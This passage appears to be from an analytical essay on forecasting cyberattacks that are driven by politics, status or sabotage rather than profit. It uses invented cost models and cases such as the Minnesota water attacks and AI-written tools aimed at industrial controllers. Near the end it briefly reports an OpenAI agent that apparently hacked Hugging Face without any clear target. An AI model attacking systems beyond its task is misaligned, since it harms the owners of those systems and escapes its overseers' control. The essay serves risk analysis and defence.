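In April 2026, the US government warned of disruption at drinking water and wastewater systems (EPA, 2026). In late July, somebody attacked more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. Intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably responsible (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In the town of Braham, a water operator found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped (McLaughlin, 2026). Some utilities lost pressure or had flooding, but the attack did not contaminate any water (CPO Magazine). Elsewhere, attacks on water systems led to boil-water notices and forced staff to run equipment by hand for long periods.

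The Hacker News links the same group to October attacks on refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets. The attackers tried to spoil the food by forcing the units to heat and defrost constantly.

None of this would have made sense to an extortionist, because small towns can't pay much. Nobody seems to have asked them to, either. A 31st ransom is worth as much as the first, but a 31st town adds little to a news story that already has 30. A new country or a new kind of target adds much more. Attackers who want attention should therefore keep changing targets, while criminals should repeat what works. The move from American pumps to French freezers fits that pattern, though a state testing which kinds of pressure work might make the same choices.

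Activists without state backing are rarer among these attackers. They have the motive but usually lack the money and the skills. A free agent framework such as ARTEX partly makes up for this, so AI could make the biggest difference to the groups that have done the least damage so far.

### Hackers who want an audience

Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, broke into Microsoft, Samsung, Nvidia and other large companies in 2021 and 2022. It sometimes asked for money. It also demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on how fast its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency and publish the source code of its drivers. One member, Arion Kurtaj, was 17 when he leaked footage of an unreleased *Grand Theft Auto* game. A US government review board concluded in 2023 that the group acted at various times for notoriety, money and amusement.

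For attackers who do not work for profit, V depends on who notices the attack. A famous company with nothing valuable to steal can be a better target than an obscure one with valuable files. These attackers may also act when the expected penalty from arrest far exceeds any income, either because they are young enough to expect a light sentence or because they don't think about arrest.

It is unclear whether AI will make status attacks more common. It lets people with little skill attempt them, but other hackers admire a break-in for its difficulty and may stop admiring it once anybody can do it with a free tool. Status seekers would then need bigger or stranger targets to get the same reaction. Status can matter inside governments too. Kashfi told Uren that some Iranian hackers had treated being named in American sanctions as a stamp of approval, and that their employers had rewarded some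 of them for it.

### Capabilities that criminals would neglect

| Capability | Why the profit model expects little criminal use | Who would still want it |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting water or power | Small utilities can't pay much, and the attack attracts the police | States in conflict, ideological attackers |
| Destroying data for good | The attacker has nothing to sell | States, as with NotPetya |
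| Staying hidden for months | Long hours of work with no income | Spies |
| Breaking into one very well-defended organisation | Easier victims are plentiful | Spies, and thieves if it holds enough money |
| Producing political propaganda | Few buyers | States such as Iran and China |

With the invented costs, a criminal would lose $10,250 on each town water utility that would never pay a ransom. An agency that wanted the disruption would accept that expense, and with $1 million it could attack about 97 towns, or 800 if AI cut the labour by 90%. The capability that would most increase an extortionist's income would also most increase the number of targets a saboteur could attack, even though the profit model does not forecast sabotage.

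Extortionists sometimes disrupt essential services. In 2021, the group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down its fuel pipeline. DarkSide then said that it wanted to make money and not cause problems for society, and the group closed within about a week. A saboteur would have sought the disruption, which was a drawback for a group seeking profit.

Someone is already using AI to prepare for attacks of this kind. In August 2026 the NSA, the FBI and other American agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-written tools against industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and other machinery. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agencies believed AI had dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to make such tools. They thought the attackers were probably exploring systems in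 order to disrupt them later. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that once the first half of such an operation is done, the rest takes little effort. Proctor's company would benefit from more demand for testing, but the advisory supports his concern.

*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported in October on research showing that AI's skill at such attacks was improving. So far, though, the actual disruption has needed little skill. An analyst at WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the attackers had used unsophisticated methods on equipment with weak passwords or none. AI was probably not necessary in these cases. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) gives AI a larger role in the wave of attacks on utilities.

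If a lack of expertise was holding these attackers back, AI should lead to more and worse attacks. If weak passwords were enough to get in, the number of attacks depends mainly on how many people want to carry them out. Better defence would help in either case. In a 2026 exercise, a water-sector organisation detected and responded to a simulated break-in by US government testers.

### Intent, resources and restraint

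A forecaster who can't use profit could ask what an attacker wants (intent), what it is able to spend and do (resources), and what stops it from acting (restraint). Intent sets V, the value of a successful attack. Resources set the budget and the chance of success. Restraint can go into the equation as an expected cost. Let q be the chance that an attempt exposes the attacker, and X what the attacker would then lose, for instance through sanctions, retaliation or the loss of access elsewhere. An attempt is worthwhile when

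s × (V − h) − c − q × X > 0

Suppose a break-in is worth $1 million to each of two agencies. Suppose also that using AI agents raises the chance of getting in from 2% to 4% and cuts labour by 90%, but raises the chance of exposure from 1% to 5% because the agents are easy to detect. The table gives the value of one attempt.

| Method | Bold agency (exposure costs $100,000) | Cautious agency (exposure costs $1 million) |
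|---|---|---|
| People | $18,795 | $9,795 |
| AI agents | $34,955 | −$10,045 |

The same tool almost doubles the value of an attempt for one agency but leaves the cautious agency worse off. These figures illustrate Uren's argument about China and Western agencies. SilkParasite's use of AI instead changes X, the loss from exposure. If cheap replacement tools halved that loss for the cautious agency, an attempt using AI agents would be worth slightly more to it than one using people ($14,955 compared with $14,795).

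Every number in that table is invented, and a forecaster would struggle to replace them with real ones. Ransom payments are recorded on a public ledger and negotiators publish prices every quarter, but nobody publishes how much Iran values shutting down a pump in Minnesota.

Non-financial motives can also change much faster than the desire for money. After the attacks on French supermarkets, Persian-language commentary warned that European infrastructure could be next if Europe took part in military action against Iran. Forecasting those attacks would require forecasting the war as well. Some attacks may involve no human intent at all. Otto mentions an incident in summer 2026 in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently without aiming at particular targets.

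Analysts used to estimate a group's resources from its output, so seven families of custom software implied a sizeable team. With AI, a few people could produce them. AI also complicates attribution, because investigators link attacks by their shared habits and tools. Uren expects attribution to become much harder if other groups build tools the way SilkParasite does.

Restraint is the hardest to measure because observers can see it only when a group abandons it. A group that has access to a power company's systems and does nothing might fear retaliation, lack the ability to do damage, or be waiting for an order. These possibilities look the same from outside but imply very different risks.

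There are also too few acts of sabotage to calculate a rate. If no state had caused a long blackout in a given country for ten years, and the risk had been constant, the yearly chance could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. A profit forecaster can check a prediction against hundreds of ransom payments within a year. For sabotage, conditional forecasts make more sense, such as the chance of an attack on water systems within three months of a military strike, revised when governments report new preparations.
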